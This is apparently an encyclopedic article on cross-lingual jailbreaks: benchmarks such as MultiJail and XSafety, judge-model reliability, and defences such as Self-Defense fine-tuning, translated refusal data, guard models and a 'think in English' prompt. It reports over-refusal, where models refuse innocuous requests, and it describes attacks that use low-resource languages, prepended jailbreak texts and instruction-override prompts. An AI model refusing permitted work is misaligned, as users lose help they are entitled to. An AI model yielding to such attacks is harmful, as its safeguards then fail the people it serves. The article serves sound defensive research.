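# Chinese defences against cross-lingual jailbreaks: multilingual safety data, translation and English-anchored methods

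## The language gap in chatbot safety and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or self-harm. Most of that training has been in English, and it carries over imperfectly to other languages. In 2023, a request that ChatGPT refused in English could get a full answer in Bengali or Thai. The language gap is the difference between how often a model gives harmful answers in English and in another language. In a cross-lingual jailbreak, someone exploits this gap to get a harmful answer by making the request in a language where the model's safety training is weak.

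Chinese research groups were among the first to measure the gap, and they have since proposed many defences against it. "Chinese" here means based at universities and companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, or at laboratories that Chinese companies run abroad. The term refers to institutions, not authors' nationalities, and a paper with foreign co-authors can still count. Some work is hard to classify. Alibaba's DAMO Academy in Singapore produced one of the two main test sets with Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, and one author also held a post at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. That university and Tencent AI Lab produced the other test set, with research funding from the Hong Kong government.

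### How a model learns to refuse, and in which language

A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pre-training, teaches it grammar, facts and a good deal of translation, but does not teach it to refuse requests. It learns that in safety fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to respond to harmful requests.

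OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied GPT-4 in 2023, describes the usual training method. Human trainers write sample answers, which the model learns to imitate. They also rank several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as a reward that pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If trainers rank refusals highly for some kinds of request, the chatbot learns to refuse them. OpenAI added a further reward from a classifier that applied a written rubric. This rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. OpenAI included the reward for answering because an early version had begun refusing innocuous requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

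This procedure doesn't depend on English, but the examples and rankings have to be in some language. According to a footnote in the system card, OpenAI built and tested its safety measures "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view" and had not robustly tested them in other languages. Academic research also focused mostly on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues. For 2024 they counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 that covered any other language. They also examined 24 top-ranked models with published system reports, of which 20 supported many languages and five reported safety training and testing in more than one.

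Pre-training data is mostly English too, but there is so much of it that a model can apparently still learn enough Bengali to answer a dangerous question in it. English made up 92.65% of the training data of GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, and Bengali less than 0.01%, according to figures collected by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) in *All Languages Matter*. Yet they found that ChatGPT could follow requests and reply coherently in Bengali and Hindi. Even a tiny share of such a large corpus is a lot of text, and a model can use much of what it learns in English when it works in other languages. Refusal examples are far scarcer, so a language with a similarly small share of them may have almost none. As Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the problem in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, models acquire their languages in pre-training, and the later safety stage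 does not cover what they acquired.

Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway, and its answer doesn't show which. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue mainly for the second account. They ran three open models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Using ten high-resource languages (those with much text in training data), they found the direction of the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then scored requests in other languages along that direction. Harmful requests in low-resource languages (those with little text)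 still scored higher than harmless ones, but too low to fall in the range where the models normally refuse. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that this comparison was too easy because the harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. They measured how often it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With plainly harmless requests, the result on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless requests worded like harmful ones, it stayed at 0.993 in French but dropped to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Some of that drop may come from the translations,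 because a small machine translation model produced them and could easily have blurred a distinction that depends on one word. Balani and Panda's controls make it unlikely that translation explains the whole drop, though nine languages is a small sample.

A third study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), looked for the internal signal that precedes refusal in English. For harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the signal was less than a tenth as strong as in English in most of the combinations of model and language tested. Models probably fail in both ways, sometimes recognising harm without acting on it and sometimes not recognising it, with recognition weakest in the languages where they have seen least text. A modest correction may be enough to defend against the first failure, but the second requires either more training in the language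 or translation.

### MultiJail and XSafety

In a small first trial, Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages, then gave them to ChatGPT. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They classified languages by their share of the CommonCrawl web corpus, a standard source of training text. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the corpus each, medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

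MultiJail, the full test set, adds 300 requests to those 15. Deng and colleagues took the new requests from conversations in which people hired by the AI company Anthropic tried to provoke bad behaviour from a model, keeping only the opening sentence of each. The 315 English requests cover 18 kinds of harm. Native speakers translated each one into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of 97%.

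XSafety, the test set of Wang and colleagues, is much larger, with 2,800 items in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. The languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German, chosen because many people speak them and models could already converse in them. Thirteen of the issues come from a Chinese-language benchmark, from which Wang and colleagues removed items tied to China by hand. The fourteenth, on everyday physical dangers, comes from an English-language benchmark. Wang and colleagues avoided the OpenAI and Anthropic collections that MultiJail draws on, since models might already have been trained on them. Google Translate produced the first translations, and professional proofreaders then changed 15.5% of the items in a first round and 3.4% in a second.

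MultiJail and XSafety measure somewhat different things. MultiJail consists of requests that a model should, in principle, refuse or deflect. XSafety also includes insults, prejudiced remarks, messages from people in low spirits, attempts to make the model recite its hidden instructions, and multiple-choice questions about physical dangers, which a model can get wrong through ignorance. An "unsafe" answer on XSafety is therefore often milder than one on MultiJail, and percentages from the two should not be compared directly.

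MultiJail is widely used, but some of its translations are also poor and some of its requests may be harmless. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford had native speakers re-read all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in 66 more, about 11% in all. One translation changed a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. A model used as a rater also classed 45 of the 315 English requests as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. These faults affect results for single requests more than overall results, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were in particular languages.

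### The first measurements

The table gives the 2023 results on MultiJail for ChatGPT and GPT-4, as percentages of the 315 requests. Answers that were neither unsafe nor invalid counted as safe.

| Language | Resource level | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | reference | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Chinese | high | 2.22 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 0.00 |
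| Italian | high | 2.86 | 0.32 | 2.54 | 0.32 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.94 | 1.27 | 4.76 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | medium | 6.03 | 0.32 | 3.49 | 1.27 |
| Korean | medium | 9.84 | 1.59 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| Thai | medium | 18.10 | 2.54 | 5.08 | 0.95 |
| Bengali | low | 28.25 | 8.25 | 12.70 | 4.13 |
| Swahili | low | 7.94 | 0.32 | 6.35 | 1.59 |
| Javanese | low | 8.57 | 11.43 | 11.43 | 13.33 |
| Average without English | | 10.19 | 2.89 | 5.96 | 2.57 |

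ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to two of the 315 requests in English and to 89 in Bengali. Deng and colleagues conclude that the risk grows as resources shrink, and ChatGPT's average unsafe rates fit that pattern, at 4.34% for high-resource languages, 11.32% for medium-resource and 14.92% for low-resource. But Bengali raises the low-resource average considerably. Without it, Swahili and Javanese average about 8.3%, below the medium-resource languages, and Thai did worse than either. With GPT-4, the low-resource languages stay clearly above the others even without Bengali. Resource level is only a rough guide to where a model will fail.

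Exploiting this gap takes no skill. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose slightly, to 11.15%. Placing a widely shared English jailbreak text in front of each request raised the rate to 72.06% in English and an average of 80.92% in the other languages, so the jailbreak text increased unsafe responses much more than switching languages did. These figures are all for one language at a time, and an attacker who can try several languages succeeds more often.

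On XSafety, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of items in English and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages, with Bengali worst again at 37.4%. Google's PaLM-2 gave unsafe answers to 10.3% in English and 18.7% on average in the others. Averages like these can mislead a developer choosing between models. When Yong and colleagues recalculated the XSafety results by each model's worst language, PaLM-2 was safer than ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT was safer on average.

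These measurements are of models from 2023, and the pattern no longer holds for every model. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 newer model configurations and found that 22 were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

### Who decides that an answer is unsafe

A run of MultiJail on one model yields 3,150 answers in ten languages, too many for people to read each time a researcher changes something. So both groups handed the job to a judge model. Google Translate turned each answer into English, and the judge then read the request with the translated answer and assigned a label. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4, with the labels safe, unsafe and invalid. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT, which had to say yes or no to the question whether the answer was safe. (The multiple-choice items have an answer key and needed no judge.)

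Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human raters in their preliminary trial and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues had three annotators check 1,400 of ChatGPT's verdicts, and they judged 88.5% of them correct. Using GPT-4, a stronger model, as the judge did not help. On 100 cases where the two models disagreed, the annotators sided with ChatGPT 76 times, mostly because GPT-4 had flagged harmless answers as unsafe.

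An error rate of 11.5% is large compared with an unsafe rate of 1%, and for measuring the language gap, the most important question is whether the errors fall evenly across languages. Wang and colleagues provide figures to check this from a second round, in which people labelled 4,000 answers in eight languages. The judge rated 2.0% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, against an average of 10.4% in the other seven languages. People rated 2.3% and 8.5% unsafe, so the judge overstated the gap by about two percentage points. For LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, the judge's unsafe rates differed from the human ones, but the gap was the same, about 15 points. Both sets of labels show a real gap, but a reported narrowing of two or three points is within the judge's margin of error. The eight languages did not include Bengali, which had the worst results in both test sets.

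These checks could also miss harm that translation had removed or introduced, because Deng and colleagues' human raters read the same English translations as the judge, and Wang and colleagues chose their raters for their English. Later studies have partly addressed this problem. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared its judge with native speakers and found kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for the choice between safe and unsafe. Zhang and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.83 for a newer judge, GPT-5.2, with native speakers reading the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers.

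Other results raise doubts about how consistent judge models are. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on the same answers in English and in five translations. On requests about violence and crime, five of the judges gave matching safety verdicts across languages about 94% of the time or more, and the sixth, GPT-4o-mini, did so about 85% of the time. On subtler material such as financial advice, two other judges' verdicts matched only 87% and 80% of the time. On that material, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other five, also called most of the English answers unsafe. Using several judges is an obvious precaution, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual work, found that reliance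 on a single judge was widespread.

### Answers that make no sense

A model may give little dangerous advice in a language because it barely speaks that language. Deng and colleagues use a third label, invalid, for replies that are irrelevant or do not form natural sentences. Llama2-chat had an average unsafe rate of 2.82% outside English, compared with 10.19% for ChatGPT, but 22.47% of its answers were invalid, and in Bengali 40.63% were. Deng and colleagues say they could not tell how much of the low unsafe rate was due to safety and how much to incoherence.

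The results for Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training, show even more clearly how invalid answers can make a language look safer than it is. Vicuna's unsafe rate was 57.14% in English and 23.49% in Bengali, but 74.60% of the Bengali answers were invalid and only 1.90% were safe. More than nine in ten of the valid Bengali answers were unsafe.

XSafety's judge had no such third label, so it would normally have labelled a rambling reply with no harmful content as safe. The same problem can make a defence look more effective than it is. Training that damages a model's Swahili will lower its unsafe rate in Swahili, and only a count of invalid answers or a separate test of ordinary ability will show why. The risk looks smaller among strong recent models. Zhang and colleagues checked xAI's Grok models, the only family in which they suspected incomprehension, and attributed 2.2%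 of the answers to it.

### Where a defence can act

To close the gap, a developer can change the model, change its input, or add a component between the model and the user.

Changing the model means fine-tuning it further on safety data that includes other languages. This data is hard to get because native speakers who can write good refusals in a language such as Javanese are expensive to hire, so most of the effort has gone into getting examples from models, translation, or the model's own behaviour in English. The training affects every later conversation and doesn't add to the cost of running the chatbot, but it requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. It can also make the model worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax.

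A prompt-based defence adds an instruction to each request without changing the model. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language, hoping to trigger the refusals it had learned in English. Anyone who builds a product on someone else's model can add such an instruction in an afternoon. The defence relies on the model following that instruction, which the attacker's text in the same prompt may contradict.

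The remaining option is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the request before it reaches the chatbot, or the answer before it reaches the user. It can work in the original language or on an English translation, since classifiers are trained mostly in English. The operator can replace the guard model without changing the chatbot, and it protects chatbots whose own safety training is poor. However, each screening adds cost and delay, and a mistranslation can hide a harmful request from the classifier, for example by turning "hot-wiring a car" into "warming up a car".

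## Self-Defense: safety training data written and translated by the model itself

In the 2023 paper that introduced MultiJail, Deng and colleagues also proposed Self-Defense, a method in which the model itself writes safety examples in many languages, which avoids hiring native speakers. It adapts Self-Instruct, an earlier technique that builds a large training set by showing a model a few sample instructions and asking for more like them. Self-Defense is unrelated to LLM Self Defense, which has a model check answers for harm and involves no training.

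### The algorithm

The starting point is a model and a small set of English seed examples, each of which pairs a request with a response. Some of the requests are harmful and their responses decline them. The rest are ordinary questions with useful answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer shows the model the seeds and asks for more pairs of both kinds, all in English.
2. The same model translates every English pair, request and response alike, into each target language.
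3. The developer merges the English pairs and the translations into one training set.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on that set.

With *n* English pairs and *k* target languages, the training set has *n* × (*k* + 1) pairs. (As printed, the algorithm adds each finished translation to the material for the next one, which would double the set with every language. The size that Deng and colleagues report shows that they translated only the English pairs.)

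The model writes the harmful pairs from an instruction to produce inappropriate requests that could train a content filter, each with a detailed explanation of why it is inappropriate. At least half of the requests must be commands, the topics must vary, and no two explanations may open with the same words. Some requests should imitate users who try to persuade a model to break its rules. The model never has to write a harmful answer, which is probably why a model with safety training complies. A second instruction is for ordinary questions with suitable answers, and a third is for the translations. People write only the seeds, and the method doesn't include a check of the translations.

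Suppose the first step produces two English pairs. In one, a user asks how to read a colleague's private email, and the response explains that this would invade the colleague's privacy and probably break the law. In the other, a user asks how to keep cut flowers fresh, and the response recommends trimming the stems and changing the water. The model translates both pairs into nine target languages, including Swahili, which makes 20 training examples with the English originals. Fine-tuning on the Swahili email pair makes the model more likely to answer the Swahili request with the Swahili explanation. The flower pair does the same for an ordinary answer. Without harmless pairs like this one, the model could fit the data by refusing every request in Swahili.

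### The test on ChatGPT

Deng and colleagues tested the method with little training data. They made 50 English pairs, 15 harmful and 35 ordinary, and translation into the nine other languages of MultiJail brought the total to 500. The data therefore included only 15 different harmful requests, each in ten languages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT using OpenAI's service, with three passes over the data.

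On plain MultiJail requests, the average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%, a relative reduction of 61%. When a known English jailbreak text preceded each request, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%. This drop is larger in percentage points but smaller in relative terms, at 26%.

The training languages were also the test languages, so the result doesn't show whether the new refusals would extend to other languages, such as Tamil or Hausa. Results for SeaLLM-v2, another model in the paper, give some reason to doubt that they would. Some of the same researchers had built SeaLLM-v2 for Southeast Asian languages, and it had lower unsafe rates than GPT-4 in Thai (4.44%), Vietnamese (2.86%) and Javanese (6.03%). Its rate was 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili, and most of its other answers in those two languages were incoherent. SeaLLM-v2 also had extra pre-training in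 the Southeast Asian languages, so safety examples may explain only part of the difference. Deng and colleagues don't report results for a version of ChatGPT trained only on the English pairs, which would have shown how much the translations added.

### How much of the data should be about safety

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests in the training data. They measured safety as the percentage of safe answers on a sample of MultiJail, averaging the results with and without the jailbreak text. They measured usefulness as the average accuracy on two multilingual tests. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. X-CSQA consists of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

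| Measure | 0% safety data | 30% safety data | 70% safety data | 100% safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, plain requests | 82.33 | 93.00 | 95.33 | 97.67 |
| Safe, with jailbreak text | 37.00 | 34.00 | 69.00 | 83.67 |
| Safety score | 59.67 | 63.50 | 82.17 | 90.67 |
| XNLI | 40.00 | 40.00 | 31.67 | 23.33 |
| X-CSQA | 53.33 | 42.78 | 50.00 | 47.22 |
| Usefulness score | 46.67 | 41.39 | 40.83 | 35.28 |

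As the share of safety data grows, the safety score rises from 59.67 to 90.67 and usefulness falls from 46.67 to 35.28. For plain requests, most of the safety gain comes with the first 30%. Against the jailbreak text, 34% of answers are safe with 30% safety data, no better than the 37% with none.

That complicates the main result, because the main test also used a 30% share, and there the unsafe rate under the jailbreak text fell by 21 points. Under that text, 17.60% of ChatGPT's answers were safe before any fine-tuning, compared with 37% after fine-tuning on ordinary pairs alone. The two percentages come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but much of the improvement against the jailbreak text may have come from fine-tuning itself and little from the safety examples. For plain requests, the safety examples clearly helped.

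The samples were small. Each safety figure comes from 30 requests in each of ten languages. (The paper gives the total as 270, but the percentages fit 300.) The difference between 37% and 34% is nine answers, which could easily be due to chance. Each usefulness test had 180 questions. The X-CSQA score drops by more than ten points at 30% safety data and then recovers most of the loss at 70%, which looks like noise. The overall fall in usefulness, across 360 questions, is too large to be due to chance alone. At 100% safety data, the XNLI score is below the 33% that random guessing would give, so the model probably often failed to pick any of the three options, perhaps because it refused. The table has no column for the original ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning itself reduced usefulness.

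Deng and colleagues suggest that the refusals in the training data caused the loss. Although the instruction had asked for detailed and varied explanations, most responses rejected the request and gave only a brief reason. The researchers recommend longer responses that explain the danger and try to dissuade the user, but they did not test this. The shrinking share of ordinary pairs is at least as plausible a cause, since at 100% the model saw no ordinary answers.

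Later work at Alibaba shows that a model can give safe answers without refusing. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the company's Qwen team trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, with rewards rather than example answers. When the team rewarded safety alone, the chatbot refused 96.6% of the test prompts, about nine-tenths of which were harmful. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the chatbot refused 5.3%. An outside classifier, WildGuard, still rated 98.1% of this version's answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. A larger Qwen model used as a judge rated only 86.5% safe, against 99.7% for the version trained on safety alone, so the more helpful version probably gave some harmful answers.

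### Translated questions with stock refusals

A developer can also translate existing English harmful questions and attach refusals to them. Li, Shi and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, with co-authors in Singapore, did this in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 745 English questions from earlier research and translated them with Microsoft's translation service into Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese and Swahili.

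To catch bad translations, they translated each question back into English and compared the result with the original. A small language model converted the original question *q* and the back-translation *q′* into lists of numbers, *e(q)* and *e(q′)*, that represent their meanings. The similarity score was the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(*q*, *q′*) = *e(q)* · *e(q′)* / (‖*e(q)*‖ ‖*e(q′)*‖)

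Li and colleagues dropped a question from every language if it scored below 0.85 in any one of them. They set this threshold after language experts looked at samples. This left 365 questions, just under half. The filter favours questions that are easy to translate. It can also miss a one-word error, because two sentences that differ by a word often get a high score.

For training, they chose 100 of the English questions, 50 that had drawn harmful answers from the open model Vicuna-7B and 50 that had not. Adding the translations gave 900 examples in nine languages. They kept Vicuna's safe answers and replaced unsafe or irrelevant ones with a stock apology and refusal. They then trained Vicuna for ten epochs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

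The attack success rate fell in every language, and the average dropped from 60.8% to 2.3%. Chinese had the highest remaining rate, 7.1%, while Swahili went from 92.1% to zero. Li and colleagues tested on the same collection from which they had drawn the training questions, and they don't say whether they left those questions out. Memorising them could not account for the whole drop, because they make up only about a quarter of the collection. But the other questions came from the same sources and cover the same topics, so the test was easy.

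A model that refuses almost everything would also score well on this test. Every training example began with a question that counted as malicious, and the collection is broad enough to include requests for advice on a child custody case and on using data in a political campaign. Li and colleagues asked the trained model general questions and found its answers accurate but shorter than before, though they give no figures and no over-refusal rate. The zero in Swahili is also weak evidence that the model understood the requests, because Deng and colleagues found more than half of Vicuna's Swahili answers incoherent, and a model can easily learn a stock refusal by rote.

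These results can't be compared directly with those for Self-Defense, which used fewer harmful examples and fewer epochs, and started from a much safer model. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) retested both approaches on open models. Translated safety data stopped more attacks than Self-Defense did, but it weakened Llama 3's abilities in languages other than English more.

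### How errors get into the data

In Self-Defense, the model translates its own safety training data. The translations are likely to be worst in its weakest languages, which are often the ones where it most needs good safety examples.

*CultureGuard* (2025), a project to build safety data in several languages, distinguishes translation errors that change whether a text is harmful from those that change its meaning but not how harmful it is. The first kind is probably worse for training, because the response no longer fits the request. Pairing the faulty MultiJail translation that turned hot-wiring a car into warming one up with a refusal written for the original would teach the model to refuse a harmless question. An error in the other direction would pair a harmful request with a helpful answer.

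Such changes may be common in low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a judge model to label chatbot answers in their original language and again in translation. The two labels agreed for 83.1% of the answers to Swahili requests and 72.4% of those to Igbo requests. In both languages, translation changed labels from safe to harmful more than twice as often as the reverse. Some of the disagreement may come from the judge's poor performance in Igbo, and the texts were answers, not training data. Even so, copying English labels onto Igbo translations is likely to introduce many errors.

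Many chatbots refuse to translate harmful text, so *Self-Defense* data made by such a model could lack the examples that matter most. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) dealt with this in a Hindi training set by using a guard model to pick out the unsafe texts, about 5% of the total, and sending those to Google's conventional translation service. A translator, whether a model or a person, may also soften a request without refusing it. The guidelines for *IndicSafe* (2026), a test set for South Asian languages, tell human translators not to "remove or sanitize harmful intent".

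A poor response remains poor even when it is translated perfectly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Max Zhang and colleagues trained open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, the training raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. Zhang's team attributed the increase to ambiguous refusals of borderline requests, and removing these made it smaller. Lemofouet and colleagues also report that in the Hindi project, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The same noise affects preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

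Developers can check translations in several ways. *CultureGuard* translated each text back into English and tested whether its safety label had changed. This checks directly for the more damaging kind of error, whereas Li and colleagues' similarity score measures overall closeness of meaning. However, back-translation can introduce new errors or hide the original ones. Native speakers are more reliable. For *MrGuard* (2025), another guard model, one volunteer per language scored machine-written examples 0 if the safety label had changed, 1 if only the meaning had changed and 2 if neither had changed. So few people can estimate the error rate, but they cannot remove the errors from a large data set.

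### Larger data sets from Chinese laboratories

Since 2025, Alibaba teams have used the same basic method on a far larger scale, mostly to train guard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and others synthetic. As in Self-Defense, the Qwen team gave a model seed prompts and asked for more. To make the prompts more varied, they required particular keywords in each category of harm. They also generated harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the classifier would not treat the shared words as signs of danger. Safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe answers, so the team generated those with models that had only been pre-trained.

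Several Qwen models then voted on the label for each sample. Against a set labelled by people, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 would mean no missed harms and no false alarms. Alibaba's translation model, Qwen-MT, translated the material into 15 more languages. The team checked the translations for mixed languages, had a model judge their quality and reviewed a random selection by hand. They don't report how many translations failed.

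The Qwen team acknowledge that errors remained in the labels. To reduce them, they split the data in half, trained models on each half and used those models to correct the labels in the other half. This improved average F1 scores by about one point or less. They also found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the classifier more permissive about borderline cases. The mix of data had a similar effect on ChatGPT in the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

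The data is still unevenly divided among languages. Chinese and English account for 48.5% of the samples, and all languages outside the top 13 share about 4.6%. On RTP-LX, a test of harmful prompts, the largest guard model scored 92.1 out of 100 in English in its strict mode and averaged 83.9 across 30 less common languages. It scored only 75.3 in Indonesian, which had the fourth-largest share of the training data, so the amount of data alone does not determine the score.

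A second Alibaba team paid more attention to translation errors in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). They had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 translate BeaverTails, an English set of requests and answers with safety labels, into 25 languages. A large language model then compared the safety of each translation with that of the original, and the team discarded pairs that no longer matched. This check could miss errors in languages that the model handles poorly. The team also had models rewrite evasive replies as helpful, harmless ones, so that the guard model would learn to let constructive answers through. The finished set has 2.8 million samples, partly because the team presented each item with several instructions.

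Translation also can't supply examples of harms that nobody wrote about in English. Lemofouet and colleagues point to two data sets that go beyond translation. LinguaSafe (2025), a test set from Shanghai AI Laboratory in 12 languages, combines prompts that were translated, adapted or written directly in the target language. The Tibetan Foundation Dataset (2026) has Tibetan data for every stage of training, including safety.

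In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) of ETH Zurich add local detail to prompts without writing each one from scratch. They remove the harmful details from an English prompt, translate the harmless template that remains, and fill the gaps with harmful or benign details from the local culture. Because the translator sees only the template, it is unlikely to refuse or soften the text. The resulting data set covers 60 languages. In tests, several models that had withstood attacks in English failed when the same attacks were translated, and the localised versions exposed further failures.

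## Asking the model to think in English

Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that, unlike Self-Defense and similar methods, requires no fine-tuning. They told ChatGPT that it was a helpful assistant and added one sentence: "Please think in English and then generate the response in the original language."

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if ChatGPT worked through a Chinese request in English first, its English safety training would take effect before it wrote the Chinese answer. They wrote the instruction in English because earlier research had found that English instructions work better for multilingual tasks.

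### The 2023 results

To limit the computing required, Wang and colleagues tested the sentence only on ChatGPT, in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French. They used three of XSafety's 14 categories: crime and illegal activity, insults, and ethics and morality. They call these the three most challenging, although elsewhere in the paper they rank everyday physical dangers first, followed by goal hijacking, in which extra text tells the model to ignore the original question. They again used ChatGPT as the judge.

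| Language | Unsafe without the sentence (%) | Unsafe with the sentence (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Russian | 13.0 | 2.7 | 10.3 |
| Japanese | 23.7 | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| French | 15.4 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Average | 16.8 | 9.7 | 7.1 |

The average fell by 42%, but Japanese, which started with the highest rate, improved least. With 200 requests in each category, the Japanese improvement amounts to about 20 answers out of 600, which could be chance. The Russian improvement is too large to be chance, though the judge's errors may have inflated it. In a separate sample of ChatGPT's Russian answers, people rated 8.7% unsafe, while the judge rated 12.6% unsafe. Wang and colleagues noticed that the sentence made answers more like ChatGPT's English ones, which often opened with an apology. If the judge was wrongly flagging some harmless Russian answers, it may have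 flagged fewer once they opened with an apology too.

All four languages have plenty of text on the web. Wang and colleagues did not try the sentence in Bengali, ChatGPT's worst language on XSafety, or in Hindi or Arabic. It may help less in languages with little text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found only a faint English refusal signal in such languages, and the link to English was equally weak whether prompts were literal translations or adapted to the local culture. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes a stronger intervention than a prompt, which adds the English refusal signal directly to a model's activations. In Belarusian, this cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 24% to 1%, but the share fell only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

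Wang and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so they would have missed any increase in over-refusal. They didn't test attackers who try to override the instruction either, for example by telling the model to ignore it or to think in another language. They acknowledge that their method is "not sufficient to resolve this issue".

Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) later tested the same wording in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, using harmful requests in ten languages on open models that accept images as well as text. It brought only marginal improvements, both in English and Chinese and in the other eight languages. The test does not overturn the 2023 result, because each request came with an image and these models may follow instructions less reliably than ChatGPT, but it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the model. Another defensive sentence in the same test, which asked for a thorough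 response, raised the attack success rate on Qwen3 models by 73.5% in English and Chinese and by 52.4% in the other languages, compared with no defence.

### What the sentence may have changed

The ChatGPT of 2023 began writing its answer immediately, without a separate reasoning stage. It could reason visibly in English only by writing some English before the answer, and Wang and colleagues do not report that it did so.

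ChatGPT could still have used English internally, but then it may not have needed the instruction to think in English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they most resemble. When models processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the activations for words that carry meaning came close to English before the models produced the word in the other language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama-2 models, but interpreted it as an English bias in the model's concepts, not as a translation step. Neither study examined ChatGPT, but if it worked the same way, it was already using something close to English when it gave unsafe answers in Japanese.

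A general reminder to be careful might have worked just as well. An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper included a second prompt, which asked ChatGPT to answer safely and did not mention English. They reported that this prompt worked best, cutting unsafe answers outside English from 19.1% to 9.7%. The final version omits it and gives the think-in-English results in the table above. Any English sentence next to a foreign-language request might also make English-style refusals more likely. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues could have compared their think-in-English prompt with an English sentence of similar length that did not mention thinking, and with an instruction to think in Japanese.

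### When models do write out their reasoning

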